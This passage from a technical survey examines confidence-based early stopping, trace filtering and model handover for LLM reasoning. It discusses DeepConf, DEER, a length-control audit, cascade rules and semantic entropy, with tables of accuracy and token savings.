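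*Entropy After ‹/Think›* (2025) combines the two approaches. It inserts the end-of-reasoning marker and measures the entropy at that point, so it needs no complete trial answer. On MATH-500 and AIME 2025, this saved 12% to 22% of tokens without reducing accuracy. The measurement can also come from another model that reads the same reasoning. A 1.5B model could stop a 70B Llama, and a local 4B model could stop Claude 3.7, which exposed its reasoning but not its log-probabilities. However, when Hosseini and colleagues tested the method on four models, it had lower average accuracy than DEER and used more tokens on every one.

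### The course of confidence over several steps

DEER checks the confidence of each trial answer separately and does not use how confidence changed over earlier steps. Hosseini and colleagues plotted confidence over successive steps and found that it typically rose early and stayed high in correct traces, but often fluctuated in wrong ones. Confidence in wrong traces also tended to rise over time, so the two groups overlapped late in the reasoning, and confidence separated them best in the early steps.

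CoDE-Stop uses this in two ways. First, its threshold for accepting a trial answer starts near 0.90 and rises to 0.95, which makes it easier to stop early on. The rise takes only two steps, so for most of a long trace the rule is almost the same as DEER's.

Second, the method keeps a running score of instability and stops when the score gets too high. If cᵢ is the confidence at step i, a step counts as unstable when

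2cᵢ − cᵢ₋₁ < 0.55

The left side is the confidence the next step would have if the latest change continued. A fall from 0.90 to 0.70 gives 0.50 and counts as unstable, while a rise from 0.30 to 0.45 gives 0.60 and does not. Earlier unstable steps get more weight. This second rule can stop a trace because its confidence stays poor, which DEER cannot do. It is meant to reduce the tokens used on wrong traces, which averaged over 25,000 for Qwen3-4B on AIME, compared with about 12,000 for correct ones.

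Compared with DEER, CoDE-Stop used 4% to 8% fewer tokens on the four models, but its average accuracy was 0.5 to 1.5 points lower. With Qwen3-4B, DEER lost 1.0 point of accuracy and saved 2,050 tokens per question, while CoDE-Stop lost another 0.5 points and saved 334 more tokens. Hosseini and colleagues call this a better trade-off. That would be true if lowering DEER's threshold to save the same number of tokens reduced accuracy even more, but the averages alone don't show whether it would.

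### How often a confident exit is wrong

Average accuracy combines exits that lose an answer the full trace would have got right with exits that keep a correct answer the full trace would have lost. Min and colleagues counted the errors directly, using complete traces from five models on five benchmarks. They drew a trial answer after every step and found the first step at which each of two rules would have stopped. One rule required a geometric mean probability above 0.95, and the other required three identical trial answers in a row. The table shows the percentage of those first exits that had a wrong answer, averaged over the models.

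| Benchmark | Confidence above 0.95 | Three identical answers |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 27.9 | 37.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 38.2 | 64.2 |
| AIME 2024 | 42.4 | 76.5 |
| OlympiadBench | 52.8 | 68.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 60.6 | 74.6 |
| Average | 44.4 | 64.1 |

A wrong exit lowers accuracy only if the model would have corrected the answer by continuing. Min and colleagues compared the answer at each exit with the one at the end of the trace. The model went on to reach the right answer after 42.4% of the wrong exits based on confidence and 54.8% of those based on repetition. Multiplying the averages implies that about 19% of all confidence exits and 35% of all repetition exits would have lost a correct final answer. Repetition may have done worse because a model can repeat the same wrong answer for several steps while it is still working on the problem.

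When Qwen3-30B stopped on a confident but wrong trial answer, it would have reached the right answer in 57.4% of cases had it continued. For R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the share was 28.7%, although the two models stopped on wrong answers at similar rates.

These figures don't measure DEER's error rate. On MATH-500, 31.9% of the first exits for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B were wrong, yet when Min and colleagues ran DEER on that model and benchmark, it answered 90.6% of the problems correctly. The count of wrong exits leaves out cases where exiting early gives a right answer and full reasoning would have given a wrong one. Those cases may explain part of the gap, but they can't explain most of it, because an exit with a wrong trial answer would normally lead to a wrong final answer.

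A more likely reason is that the count tests every step, while DEER tests only at words such as "Wait". Each test is another chance for a wrong answer to pass. If a wrong trial answer had a 5% chance of passing each time, independently, then 10 tests would let one through 40% of the time and 40 tests would do so 87% of the time. (Successive trial answers are usually similar, so the real increase is slower.)

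Two experiments support this explanation. In one, Yang and colleagues replaced "Wait" with the rarer "Alternatively" as the word that triggers a test. This cut the average number of reasoning segments from 34.4 to 10.2 and raised the 14B model's average accuracy from 69.3% to 72.6%. However, it saved less output, which was 31% shorter than full reasoning, compared with 43% shorter when using "Wait".

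The other experiment used Min and colleagues' own method, PUMA, which tests an answer only when a small embedding model finds that the latest reasoning step repeats the one before. PUMA stops only if confidence in the answer is above 0.98 and the answer is the same at the next such point. Across all models and benchmarks, it used 26.2% fewer tokens than full reasoning without losing accuracy. Testing after every step lowered the 7B model's average accuracy from 60.2% to 56.1%. Removing the confidence requirement lowered it more, to 53.7%. Confidence was therefore useful as one of several conditions, although it worked badly alone.

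An alternative is to use a stricter threshold. Min and colleagues tried values from 0.93 to 0.97 with the 7B model. On OlympiadBench, many wrong exits remained even at the strictest threshold. On GPQA-Diamond, wrong exits became rarer only at thresholds where the rule saved few tokens.

### Late trial answers

The timing of the tests matters as well as their number. Peng and colleagues replayed full traces from a function-calling benchmark and tested a trial answer wherever the model had written a word such as "Wait". They accepted answers with an arithmetic mean probability above 0.9. The share of trial answers that were both accepted and correct peaked at 42.5% at point 4 on the paper's scale of progress through the reasoning, and fell to 17.4% at point 6.

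That fall could mean that fewer answers passed or that more of those that passed were wrong. Harder questions also produce longer traces, so they make up a larger share of the late tests. Hosseini and colleagues found that confidence rises even in wrong traces, which suggests that answers that pass late are less trustworthy, but they studied other models and tasks.

Peng and colleagues' method, GLOBE, therefore uses trial answers only in the earlier part of the reasoning. It turns each segment of reasoning into an embedding and counts how often the sequence of embeddings reverses direction. After four reversals, it stops testing answers, and it ends the reasoning only if the text keeps circling without getting far from where it began. When Peng and colleagues kept testing answers in this later phase, average accuracy on three tasks fell by 2.9 points with Qwen3.6 and 4.5 points with Gemma-4.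 Token use changed by no more than 10%, so the late tests saved few tokens.

They also compared GLOBE's early stops with full reasoning, question by question. "Lost" is the percentage of the questions full reasoning got right that an early stop got wrong. "Rescued" is the percentage of the questions full reasoning got wrong that an early stop got right. The net effect is approximate because it combines these rates with Qwen3.6's accuracy from the main tests.

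| Task | Lost | Rescued | Net effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.94% | 29.8% | about 0 |
| Function calls | 4.17% | 9.56% | −1.6 points |
| Agent memory | 10.8% | 24.9% | +5.3 points |

On GSM8K, stopping early corrects nearly 30% of the problems that full reasoning gets wrong and loses less than 1% of those it gets right. These gains and losses balance because full reasoning gets so few problems wrong. The agent-memory result is the least certain, because the stored information varied between runs and could change an answer by itself.

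For function calls, 16.8% of all questions ended in an early stop with a wrong answer. Only about one in five of these, or about 3.4% of all questions, would have been answered correctly without the early stop. The rest would have been wrong anyway, so stopping them early saved tokens without reducing accuracy. On mathematics and science, Min and colleagues found that 42.4% of wrong stops lost a correct answer, about twice the share here, but some of GLOBE's stops came from its circling rule and not from confidence.

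### Thresholds on new data

A threshold that works on the questions used to set it may also fail on new ones. *LEV* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in a model that chooses from a list of options without writing any reasoning. The model runs the input through the same layers up to four times and gives a probability for each option after every pass, so stopping early means making fewer passes. As with a written trace, the question is whether a confident early answer is good enough.

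Song and colleagues first tried a confidence threshold chosen for accuracy on labelled data. On new data, confidence scores from the early passes were too high, and the threshold did worse than giving a fixed share of questions more passes with the same total compute. Stopping at a wrong early answer mattered because further passes often corrected it. On one benchmark, the 2.6-billion-parameter version was right on 63.2% of questions after one pass and 76.2% after four, so the extra passes corrected a wrong first answer on at least 13% of questions.

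The confidence scores may still have been informative despite the failure. In a separate test with two ordinary models, Song and colleagues sent the larger model the half of the questions on which the smaller one was least confident, and nearly matched the larger model's accuracy. Choosing the lowest half requires only that the scores rank the new questions well, while a fixed threshold also requires a given score to mean the same thing on the new questions as it did on the old ones.

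Their solution was to predict whether the current answer already matches the one the model would give after its last pass. The predictor's inputs include the highest option probability, the entropy and the change since the previous pass. The model's own final answer serves as the label, so a team can train the predictor on its own unlabelled traffic. The team then sets the threshold so that at least 98% of answers match the final ones, which means accuracy on the questions used to set it can't fall by more than 2 points. In the tests, this saved 15% to 24% of the computation and lowered accuracy by less than one point. That result was level with or slightly better than the fixed mix of passes.

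## Abandoning or handing over an answer when confidence falls

A system can also abandon an attempt when confidence falls, then try again or pass the problem to a stronger model. The best-known method for trying again is DeepConf, from *Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025). It aims to reduce the tokens needed for majority voting, in which a model attempts the same problem many times and the most common answer wins. With GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, majority voting over 512 reasoning traces raised accuracy on AIME 2025 from 91.8% to 97.1%, but used 323 million tokens for 30 problems. DeepConf stops low-confidence traces early and leaves them out of the vote.

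### Confidence in the candidates, not in the written token

DeepConf does not use the log-probability of the token that the model wrote. At each position it takes the k most probable candidates (k = 20 in the published set-up) and computes a token confidence:

C = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₖ) / k

The minus sign makes this look like a measure of doubt, but a *higher* value means the model is surer. When nearly all the probability is on one candidate, the others have tiny probabilities with very negative logarithms, and these dominate the average. With k = 4, for example:

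| Probabilities of the top four candidates | Token confidence |
|---|---|
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 3.46 |
| 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 1.82 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.39 |

Like a rule based on the highest probability, the score does not change when the model samples an unlikely token. If the model writes one of the 0.01 tokens in the first row, the token confidence is still 3.46, because the published code skips the entry for the written token and averages only the list of candidates. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (Liu, Liu and Ran, 2026) describes the score as a measure of how peaked the distribution is. Results for DeepConf are therefore only indirect evidence about the mean or minimum log-probability.

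The sign of the confidence score is easy to get wrong. *A Single Revision Step Improves Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives the same formula but says larger values mean more uncertainty. A program that followed this description would discard the traces in which the model was most confident.

The choice of measure can also change which model looks more confident. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, scored the same traces in several ways. On a scale from 0 to 1, DeepConf's measure gave an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model an average of 0.77 and the larger QwQ-32B 0.69. A method that combines token probabilities with the model's internal states reversed the order, giving DeepSeek 0.73 and QwQ 0.81.

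### From token confidence to a stopping rule

DeepConf averages token confidence over a sliding window of the last 2,048 tokens and scores each trace by its lowest window average.

This score is a smoothed minimum. The plain minimum would depend on a single token, and an average GPT-OSS-120B trace on AIME 2025 has about 21,000 tokens. Any text that long has places where several words would do equally well. One token with confidence 10 below normal lowers the window average by only 0.005, while 500 tokens that are each 2 below normal lower it by 0.49. The score therefore responds to long stretches of low confidence, which Fu and colleagues associate with repeated words like "wait" and "however".

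The threshold is set separately for each problem, using 16 complete traces that the model writes first. A strict version, DeepConf-low, sets it at the 90th percentile of their scores, so only one or two of the 16 pass. A lenient version, DeepConf-high, uses the 10th percentile. The model then writes more traces, and the software stops each one as soon as its current window average falls below the threshold. As with a plain minimum, a trace stopped this way would also have failed the test at the end.

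Setting a separate threshold for each problem avoids comparing scores across tasks, where they may mean different things. But the rule is then relative. The strict version tends to discard about nine in ten traces whether the problem is easy or hopeless, so the threshold can't show when to call a stronger model.

Each surviving trace votes for its answer, weighted by its score. Generation stops when one answer has at least 95% of the total weight, or after 512 traces. Across 23 pairs of model and benchmark, plain majority voting and weighting every trace by the confidence of its lowest window both averaged 83.0%. Keeping only the top tenth of traces before voting raised the average to 84.4%, so the gain comes from discarding traces rather than weighting them.

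The window adds little to that gain. Keeping the top tenth of traces by average confidence over the whole trace gave 83.9% accuracy, and using only the last 2,048 tokens gave 84.5%. Using only the first tenth of each trace gave 81.9%, which is worse than not filtering at all and a problem for abandoning bad attempts very early.

### Results against majority voting

Fu and colleagues generated 4,096 complete traces per problem, sampled from this pool for each run, and averaged the results over 64 runs. If a trace would have been stopped early, they counted only its tokens up to that point. The table compares some of the results with a majority vote over 512 traces. HMMT is a mathematics tournament run by Harvard and MIT students, and DeepSeek-8B is a Qwen3 model trained on traces from DeepSeek-R1.

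| Model and test | Majority vote | Strict version | Change in tokens | Lenient version | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 97.1% | 97.9% | −84.7% | 97.0% | −56.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 92.8% | 92.0% | −76.2% | 93.0% | −32.0% |
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2025 | 82.3% | 86.4% | −69.0% | 81.4% | −40.9% |
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 69.8% | 77.6% | −64.4% | 70.0% | −23.5% |
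| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 82.5% | 78.1% | −52.7% | 82.8% | −28.1% |

Each test has only 30 problems, so the 0.8-point differences for GPT-OSS-120B are about a quarter of a problem in either direction. For that model, voting with DeepConf took much less computation and accuracy stayed about the same. DeepSeek-8B gained more than two problems on HMMT, and Qwen3-8B lost more than one on AIME.

Token confidence accounts for only part of the savings. The majority vote always used all 512 traces, while DeepConf could stop once the votes agreed. With Qwen3-32B on AIME 2024, majority voting used 200 million tokens. DeepConf's strict version used 140 million when it had to attempt all 512 traces and 66 million when it could stop on agreement. The lenient version used 194 million and 88 million, respectively. Ending low-confidence traces therefore saved 30% in the strict version and only 3% in the lenient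 one. A plain majority vote that stopped when its answers agreed would probably achieve most of the remaining savings.

Fu and colleagues also compared DeepConf with majority votes over fewer traces. With DeepSeek-8B, the strict version of DeepConf matched majority voting's accuracy with 63% fewer tokens on average. But in eight of the 20 combinations of model and mathematics test, including GPT-OSS-120B on HMMT, it did not match majority voting's accuracy with fewer tokens.

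A strict confidence filter lowers accuracy when the most confident traces share a wrong answer. Suppose 60 of 100 traces are right and 40 share a wrong answer, but seven of the ten most confident traces are wrong. A vote among all 100 gets the problem right, while a vote among the top ten gets it wrong. When Fu and colleagues filtered finished traces by their lowest-confidence window, keeping the top 10% improved accuracy in 12 of the 20 pairs, by up to 9.4 points, and reduced it in the other eight, by up to 4.7. They attribute the losses to confidence concentrating on a wrong answer. Keeping the top 90% always changed accuracy by less than one point.

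Filtering by a different score can reduce accuracy more. Keeping only the tenth of traces with the highest average confidence cut GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy on HMMT from 92.9% to 80.3%, a loss of almost four problems. Filtering by confidence in each trace's least confident window reduced accuracy by less than one point, which is a stronger reason to use the window than its small average advantage.

### Does the score only measure length?

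Shorter traces are more often right, and longer traces have more windows in which confidence might dip. Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, therefore asked whether DeepConf's score adds any information beyond trace length.

The audit used one small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, with 16 traces for each of 200 problems from MATH-500 and 300 from GSM8K. To remove the effect of problem difficulty, Mallappa computed AUROC within each problem and averaged the results. The measure excluded traces that reached the limit of 8,192 tokens without an answer, since they would have been trivial to spot.

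To control for length within each problem, Mallappa subtracted the average from both the score and the logarithm of the length, fitted a straight line that predicted the score from the log length, and kept only the part of the score that the line did not explain.

| Measure (AUROC) | MATH-500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| DeepConf's lowest window | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| Length alone, shortest first | 0.715 | 0.636 |
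| Lowest window with length removed | 0.486 | 0.520 |

With the effect of length removed, the score was no better than guessing on either benchmark. The 95% interval on MATH-500 is wide, from 0.37 to 0.61, because only 31 of the 200 problems had both right and wrong answers. GSM8K had 96 such problems and an interval from 0.46 to 0.58, so a weak signal is still possible.

Mallappa then looked for the cause within individual traces. As a trace grew from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens on MATH-500, the confidence of its lowest 2,048-token window fell by an average of 0.74. When Mallappa shuffled the token confidences within each trace, the fall was only 0.15. Shuffling keeps every value but destroys slow drifts, in which confidence stays high or low for hundreds of tokens. When Mallappa instead kept the strength of the slow and fast fluctuations but randomised their timing, the fall was 1.10. Averaging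 over 2,048 tokens smooths away quick fluctuations but not slow drifts, so a longer trace has more chances to drift low whether or not its reasoning has gone wrong.

This explanation fits MATH-500 better than GSM8K. Three-quarters of the answered GSM8K traces were shorter than one window, so each one's score was its average confidence.

Token confidence may still contain some information about errors. Hesitation may make a model write a longer trace, in which case controlling for length also removes the part of the signal that confidence and length share. Mallappa found that wrong traces contained slightly more words like "Wait" per thousand tokens, and that confidence dropped sharply at each one before recovering over about 50 tokens. Wrong traces also had slightly more rapid jitter, which length did not explain, but combining jitter with length did not improve the ranking.

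A stopping rule must act before the trace's final length is known, so the audit tested stopping rules in a separate simulation. For each problem, four traces ran to the end to set the normal level of confidence. Various detectors were then applied to the other 12, and any trace that a detector stopped was excluded from the vote. One detector used a threshold on the 2,048-token average confidence, as in DeepConf. Another, called CUSUM, adds up shortfalls below the normal level and stops the trace when the total gets too large. The simplest alternative was to generate fewer traces, without using confidence.

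On MATH-500, generating fewer traces gave the best accuracy at every level of compute. With half the full compute it scored 90.0%, against 88.4% for the best detector. With 70% it scored 90.8%, against 89.4% for CUSUM and 88.7% for the 2,048-token average. On GSM8K, all of these methods were within 0.6 points of each other between 40% and 70% of the full compute. A fixed token limit was much worse on both datasets because it cut off long traces that would have given the right answer. A quantity that ranks finished traces well can therefore still fail when used to decide which traces to stop early.

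The gaps are small. A 1.6-point difference on MATH-500 is about three problems, and Mallappa says the experiment can't resolve gaps below about one point.

### Do the two studies conflict?

They tested DeepConf under very different conditions:

| | Fu and colleagues | Mallappa |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Five, with 8 to 120 billion parameters | One, with 1.5 billion |
| Problems | Competition mathematics and graduate science | MATH-500 and grade-school mathematics |
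| Traces per problem | Up to 512 | 16 |
| Share spent on warm-up traces | 3% of 512 | 25% |
| Comparison with trace length | No | Yes |

The room for improvement also differed. On MATH-500, a vote over Mallappa's 16 traces was right on 92.0% of problems, and at least one trace was right on 92.5%, so even a perfect filter could have corrected only one more answer. DeepSeek-8B's majority vote on HMMT was wrong on 30% of problems, so a filter could have improved accuracy far more there.

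A strict filter must start with enough traces to leave a meaningful vote. The top tenth of 512 traces is 51, while the top tenth of 16 is one or two. Liu and colleagues used Mallappa's model with 128 traces, where the top tenth is about 13. Ranking traces by their last 2,048 tokens and keeping the top tenth reduced accuracy from 93.3% to 92.3% on GSM8K, from 94.7% to 93.7% on MATH, and from 81.7% to 74.7% on science and mathematics questions from MMLU. They attribute the losses to the smaller number of traces. That is plausible for the one-point losses, but voting over 13 randomly chosen traces would probably not lose seven points on MMLU, so the filter must also have kept a disproportionate share of wrong answers.

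Larger models do not necessarily give a much sharper signal. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues, 2026) also compared traces within each problem. For GPT-OSS-120B on AIME 2025, the average confidence of the lowest tenth of windows had an AUROC of 0.60, about the same as the lowest window in Mallappa's small model, while confidence at the end of the trace had an AUROC of 0.70. On a harder set of science problems, the two scores fell to 0.53 and 0.57. With Ministral3-14B, both were between 0.33 and 0.42 on all four benchmarks, so right traces usually had lower confidence than wrong ones. DeepConf would therefore favour wrong traces from that model, and a team could discover this only by checking labelled examples first.

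Zhang and colleagues ran a variant of DeepConf with GPT-OSS-120B and 256 attempts. It tied with majority voting on AIME 2025 (27 of 30 problems) and HMMT 2025 (25 of 30). This result deserves little weight because they describe the score in reverse, which leaves it unclear what the program filtered on.

The main findings are compatible, since DeepConf may well save tokens on hard problems with hundreds of traces and may do so largely by favouring shorter traces. Neither study tested that combination. A simple experiment would be to take the 4,096 traces that GPT-OSS-120B wrote for each problem, keep the shortest tenth of each sample instead of the most confident tenth, and compare the votes. If selecting by length works as well, a system that runs traces in parallel could take the vote among the first to finish and end the rest, without using token probabilities.

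The audit is the more relevant evidence for a system limited to 16 attempts at fairly easy problems, and it supports generating fewer traces.

### Handing over to a larger model partway through

When a problem is too hard for a model, further attempts may repeat the same mistake. Shaikh (2026) proposes in *Knowing When to Ask for Help* that an agent instead keep a running estimate of whether it will succeed and hand over to a larger model when the estimate gets too low. An ordinary cascade makes this decision after the small model has finished, so the small model generates even its failed answers in full.

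The estimate, B, is the probability that the small model's finished answer would be right. It starts at the model's usual success rate, and each token changes it according to some measure of uncertainty, such as the entropy or the margin between the two most probable candidates. Let λ(e) be the logarithm of how common a reading e is in successful answers, divided by how common it is in failed ones. After t tokens,

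ln(B / (1 − B)) = ln(starting odds) + λ(e₁) + … + λ(eₜ)

For example, a model that is right 60% of the time starts with odds of 1.5. If it produces a high-entropy token, and such tokens are twice as common in failed answers as in correct ones, the odds halve to 0.75 and B falls to 43%. A second such token lowers B to 27%.

The method takes the values of λ from labelled examples rather than assuming that high entropy means failure. It assumes that the readings are independent of each other once we know whether the answer will succeed. This doesn't hold for real tokens, because uncertainty tends to persist from one token to the next. The sum then counts the same evidence several times, and B becomes too extreme.

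To decide when to hand over, let q be the larger model's chance of being right, c the cost of calling it, and d the cost of one more token from the small model, with both costs measured in errors as before. If r tokens remain, handing over costs less than finishing the answer when

B < q − c + r × d

At the last token, r is 0 and the rule becomes q − B > c. This is the optimal cascade rule of Jitkrittum and colleagues when the larger model is equally reliable on every case.

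Earlier in the answer, the formula hands over too readily because it compares handing over now only with never handing over. In Shaikh's simulation, q was 0.9, c was 0.15, d was 0.002 and answers had 40 tokens. The threshold after the first token was 0.828, well above the starting belief of 0.60, so the rule handed over 62% of queries after a single token. A better rule takes into account that another token takes little compute and may settle the question. Shaikh calculates this rule by working backwards from the last token. Its thresholds rose from 0.02 to 0.08 during the answer and jumped to 0.75 at the end, so until then the small model kept going unless the belief was very low.

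In the simulation, this rule reached 96.0% accuracy at an average cost of 0.111, compared with 95.9% at 0.140 when deciding only after the full answer. The simulated tokens satisfied the independence assumption by design, so this result mostly confirms the mathematics. A more informative test added failures whose tokens looked like those of successes. When these made up 30% of failures, accuracy dropped from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the system handed over less often because the new failures looked safe.

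### The test on real programs

Shaikh also tried the idea on 257 short Python tasks from the MBPP benchmark, using Qwen2.5-Coder models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The method was simpler than the theory's. A logistic regression estimated B from the running averages of token entropy, token log-probability and the margin between the top two candidates, and the system handed over as soon as B fell below a constant threshold. Shaikh did not give the theory's token-by-token update or its calculated thresholds a real test.

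The small model solved 62.3% of the tasks and the large one 80.9%. Of the small model's 97 failures, the large model solved 54.

| Policy | Accuracy | Tokens, relative to the small model alone |
|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 62.3% | 1.00 |
| Hand over after the full answer | 75.0% | 1.41 |
| Hand over during the answer | 74.7% | 0.98 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the system handed over 37% of tasks, on average 29% of the way through the small model's answer. Handing over the same share at random would give about 69.2%, so using the estimate added about 5.5 points.

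The token counts understate the compute needed for mid-answer escalation because they count a token from the 7B model the same as one from the 1.5B model. If compute per token is proportional to model size and the escalated tasks have average length, the relative compute is roughly 1.9 for handing over during the answer and 2.9 for waiting until the end. Handing over early still saves about a third, but it no longer uses as little compute as the small model alone.

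Early decisions also rest on weaker evidence. The AUROC of B rose from 0.51 at the start of the answer to 0.76 at the end. Entropy was at first higher in failing answers than in successful ones, but between 25% and 55% of the way through, the difference disappeared and briefly reversed. The running averages reduced this effect because they retained the earlier evidence.

Averages can also mislead when an agent alternates between reasoning and acting. *How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?* (2026) examines 500 attempts at software tasks, half of them failures. Entropy was high while the model reasoned and fell sharply when it began to write an action. The difference in entropy between failures and successes had opposite signs in the reasoning and the action, so pooling all the tokens weakens the signal. Confidence for such an agent should be estimated separately for reasoning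 and actions.

Each task in Shaikh's test was a single program with no tools, so the test did not involve an agent in this sense. The larger model also started every task from scratch, so the test didn't show whether it could use half-finished work.

In *Do I Need the Cloud?*, Younesi (2026) tested handovers in multi-step tasks, such as searching files and changing a calendar. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model proposed each action, and a small classifier estimated whether the action would fail before the system carried it out. Doubtful actions went to a 7-billion-parameter model, and the small model could resume at the next step. Across 100 scripted tasks, the small model alone completed 48% and the large one 82%. Handing 30% of actions to the large model raised the completion rate from 48% to 69%.

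Handing over the same share of actions at random completed 60% of tasks. The classifier's nine-point gain over random has a 95% interval from −0.6 to 18.8, so it could be chance. Choosing one model for the whole task, with the same share of actions going to the large model, completed 57%, and the classifier's advantage over that was clearer (an interval from 2 to 22 points). Besides token probability and entropy, the classifier used signs such as malformed arguments, earlier errors and disagreement between repeated proposals, so how much the token probabilities contributed is unknown.

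## Measurements of what token log-probabilities track

Researchers have also measured how closely confidence scores track the correctness or quality of answers, without using the scores in a cascade or stopping rule. These measurements help explain why a score misleads, but they can't show how much a stopping rule would save or how many good answers it would lose. Those results also depend on the threshold, the prices and what happens to the rejected answers.

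### Length in the score and in the marking

Researchers need to know which answers are right to compute an AUROC, and they usually use a program to mark them. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) showed in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that this marking can favour some confidence scores over others.

The reference answer to a quiz question is often one or two words, while a chat model tends to write a sentence. This difference in length distorts a common marking method, the F1 version of ROUGE-L, which measures how many words the two answers share in the same order, relative to the length of both. If the reference is "Paris", the answer "Paris" scores 1, but "The capital of France is Paris" scores only 0.29. Several earlier studies counted anything below 0.5 as wrong. The sum of the log-probabilities also tends to be lower for long answers, so it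 can agree with the marking even when neither has detected an error.

Marking errors that have nothing to do with the confidence score do little harm. Let a be the share of answers marked right that really are right, and b the share of those marked wrong that really are wrong. The formula in the paper then simplifies to

measured AUROC − ½ = (a + b − 1) × (true AUROC − ½)

If a and b are both 0.9, true values of 0.80 and 0.70 become 0.74 and 0.66. Both move towards 0.5, but the better score still has the higher value.

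Marking errors that depend on answer length can change how confidence scores rank against each other. Suppose 200 answers are short and 200 are long, half of each group are right, and a confidence score is simply higher for short answers. Its true AUROC is 0.5. Suppose the marking program wrongly fails half of the right long answers. It then passes 150 answers and fails 250, with 100 short answers in each group. The measured AUROC rises to 0.63, although the score contains no information about correctness.

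Santilli and colleagues tested eight methods of estimating confidence on four question-answering datasets and four models with about 7 billion parameters, using seven methods to mark the answers. Changing only the marking method changed which confidence methods performed best. They also tested answer length as a confidence measure. It did about as well as real confidence methods when the marking used word overlap or embeddings, but came last when a language model judged the answers.

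Santilli and colleagues had four people check each of 450 answers to find out which method of marking answers to trust. Language-model judges agreed most closely with the people. The researchers recommend using these judges, but only after checking them against people on each new task. They also warn against using the same model as judge and as part of the confidence method, since its errors could then affect both.

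Some of the cascade results on news summaries used ROUGE-L for scoring, so small differences there between the sum and the mean of token log-probabilities may come partly from the metric.

### Removing the length trend

Length distorts the score even when the grading is sound. In *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) fitted straight lines to see how uncertainty and output quality change with length. The table gives the slopes for Llama 3.1 8B, with every quantity on a normalised scale. Uncertainty is the negated sum or mean log-probability. The quality measures are COMET (a learned translation metric), accuracy and AlignScore (a learned measure of factual consistency), respectively.

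| Slope with length | German–English translation | GSM8K | News summaries (XSum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty from the sum | +0.445 | +0.418 | +0.142 |
| Uncertainty from the mean | −0.076 | −0.109 | −0.261 |
| Quality of the output | −0.027 | −0.277 | +0.062 |

As in the first cascade experiments, the sum and the mean of token log-probabilities have opposite biases, and which one misleads depends on the task. Longer solutions to GSM8K problems are more often wrong, so the sum at least moves in the right direction with length, while the mean does not. The reverse is true for news summaries.

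To correct uncertainty scores for length in a translation task, an engineer can run the model on some typical inputs, fit a line that predicts uncertainty from output length, and subtract the prediction from every later score. If the line is 1 + 0.2 × length, a 10-token output with an uncertainty of 5 is 2 above it, and a 40-token output with an uncertainty of 8 is 1 below it. With the corrected scores, a system that escalates the most uncertain outputs first would start with the short output instead of the long one.

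This step needs no labels. If quality itself varies with length, as on GSM8K, removing the whole trend would discard useful information, so the method fits a second line to labelled examples to predict quality from length, and adds that trend back.

Vashurin and colleagues measured the result with the prediction rejection ratio, which is 0 for random ranking and 1 for perfect ranking. These are the figures for Llama 3.1 8B before and after correction. The translation row averages results from eight test sets, scored with COMET.

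| Task | Sum | Mean | Mean entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 0.37 → 0.46 | 0.41 → 0.49 | 0.44 → 0.55 |
| GSM8K | 0.32 → 0.33 | 0.30 → 0.38 | 0.34 → 0.40 |
| XSum | 0.33 → 0.36 | 0.37 → 0.37 | 0.36 → 0.35 |

The gains on GSM8K and XSum are consistent with the slopes. On GSM8K, the correction improved the mean, which had sloped in the wrong direction, and hardly changed the sum. On XSum, it improved the sum but not the mean.

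The translation gains are less certain. In Vashurin and colleagues' regressions, 45 of the 72 combinations of model, test set and metric had a statistically significant trend with length, although most trends were small and the paper describes translation metrics as largely independent of length. The gain also depended on the metric. Averaged over three models, the correction raised the sum's ratio by 0.09 under COMET and 0.18 under MetricX, and the mean's by 0.05 and 0.02, respectively. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect how each metric treats long translations, the problem Santilli and colleagues identified.

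When Mallappa removed the effect of length from DeepConf's score on reasoning traces, almost no signal remained. In translation, removing the effect of length made the signal stronger. A team can't know in advance whether a score's signal comes from length or is obscured by it, so it's worth running a regression that controls for length before relying on the score.

### One answer in many wordings

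A model can put most of its probability on one answer but split it among several phrasings. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of France and gives a probability of 0.4 to "Paris", 0.3 to "It's Paris", 0.2 to "The capital of France is Paris" and 0.1 to "Lyon". The most probable string has a log-probability of −0.92, even though the model puts 0.9 on the right city. On another question it gives 0.6 to "1912" and 0.4 to "1913", so the most probable string has a log-probability of −0.51. If the threshold on summed token log-probabilities fell between these two values, the system would escalate only the question about France, although the model gives "Paris" a total probability of 0.9 and "1912" only 0.6.

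Semantic entropy deals with this by pooling answers that mean the same. The system samples several answers, and a second model checks whether each pair imply each other. Answers that do so form a group, whose probability P(c) is the total probability of the distinct strings in it. The score is then the entropy over groups:

H = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

In the example, the entropy is 1.28 nats over the four strings and 0.33 nats over the two cities. The second value is a much better measure of the model's uncertainty.

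*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that pooling answers by meaning recovers a sensible confidence. The researchers drew 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and took the share in the largest group as the model's confidence. They ran more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two mathematics datasets and two sets of factual questions.

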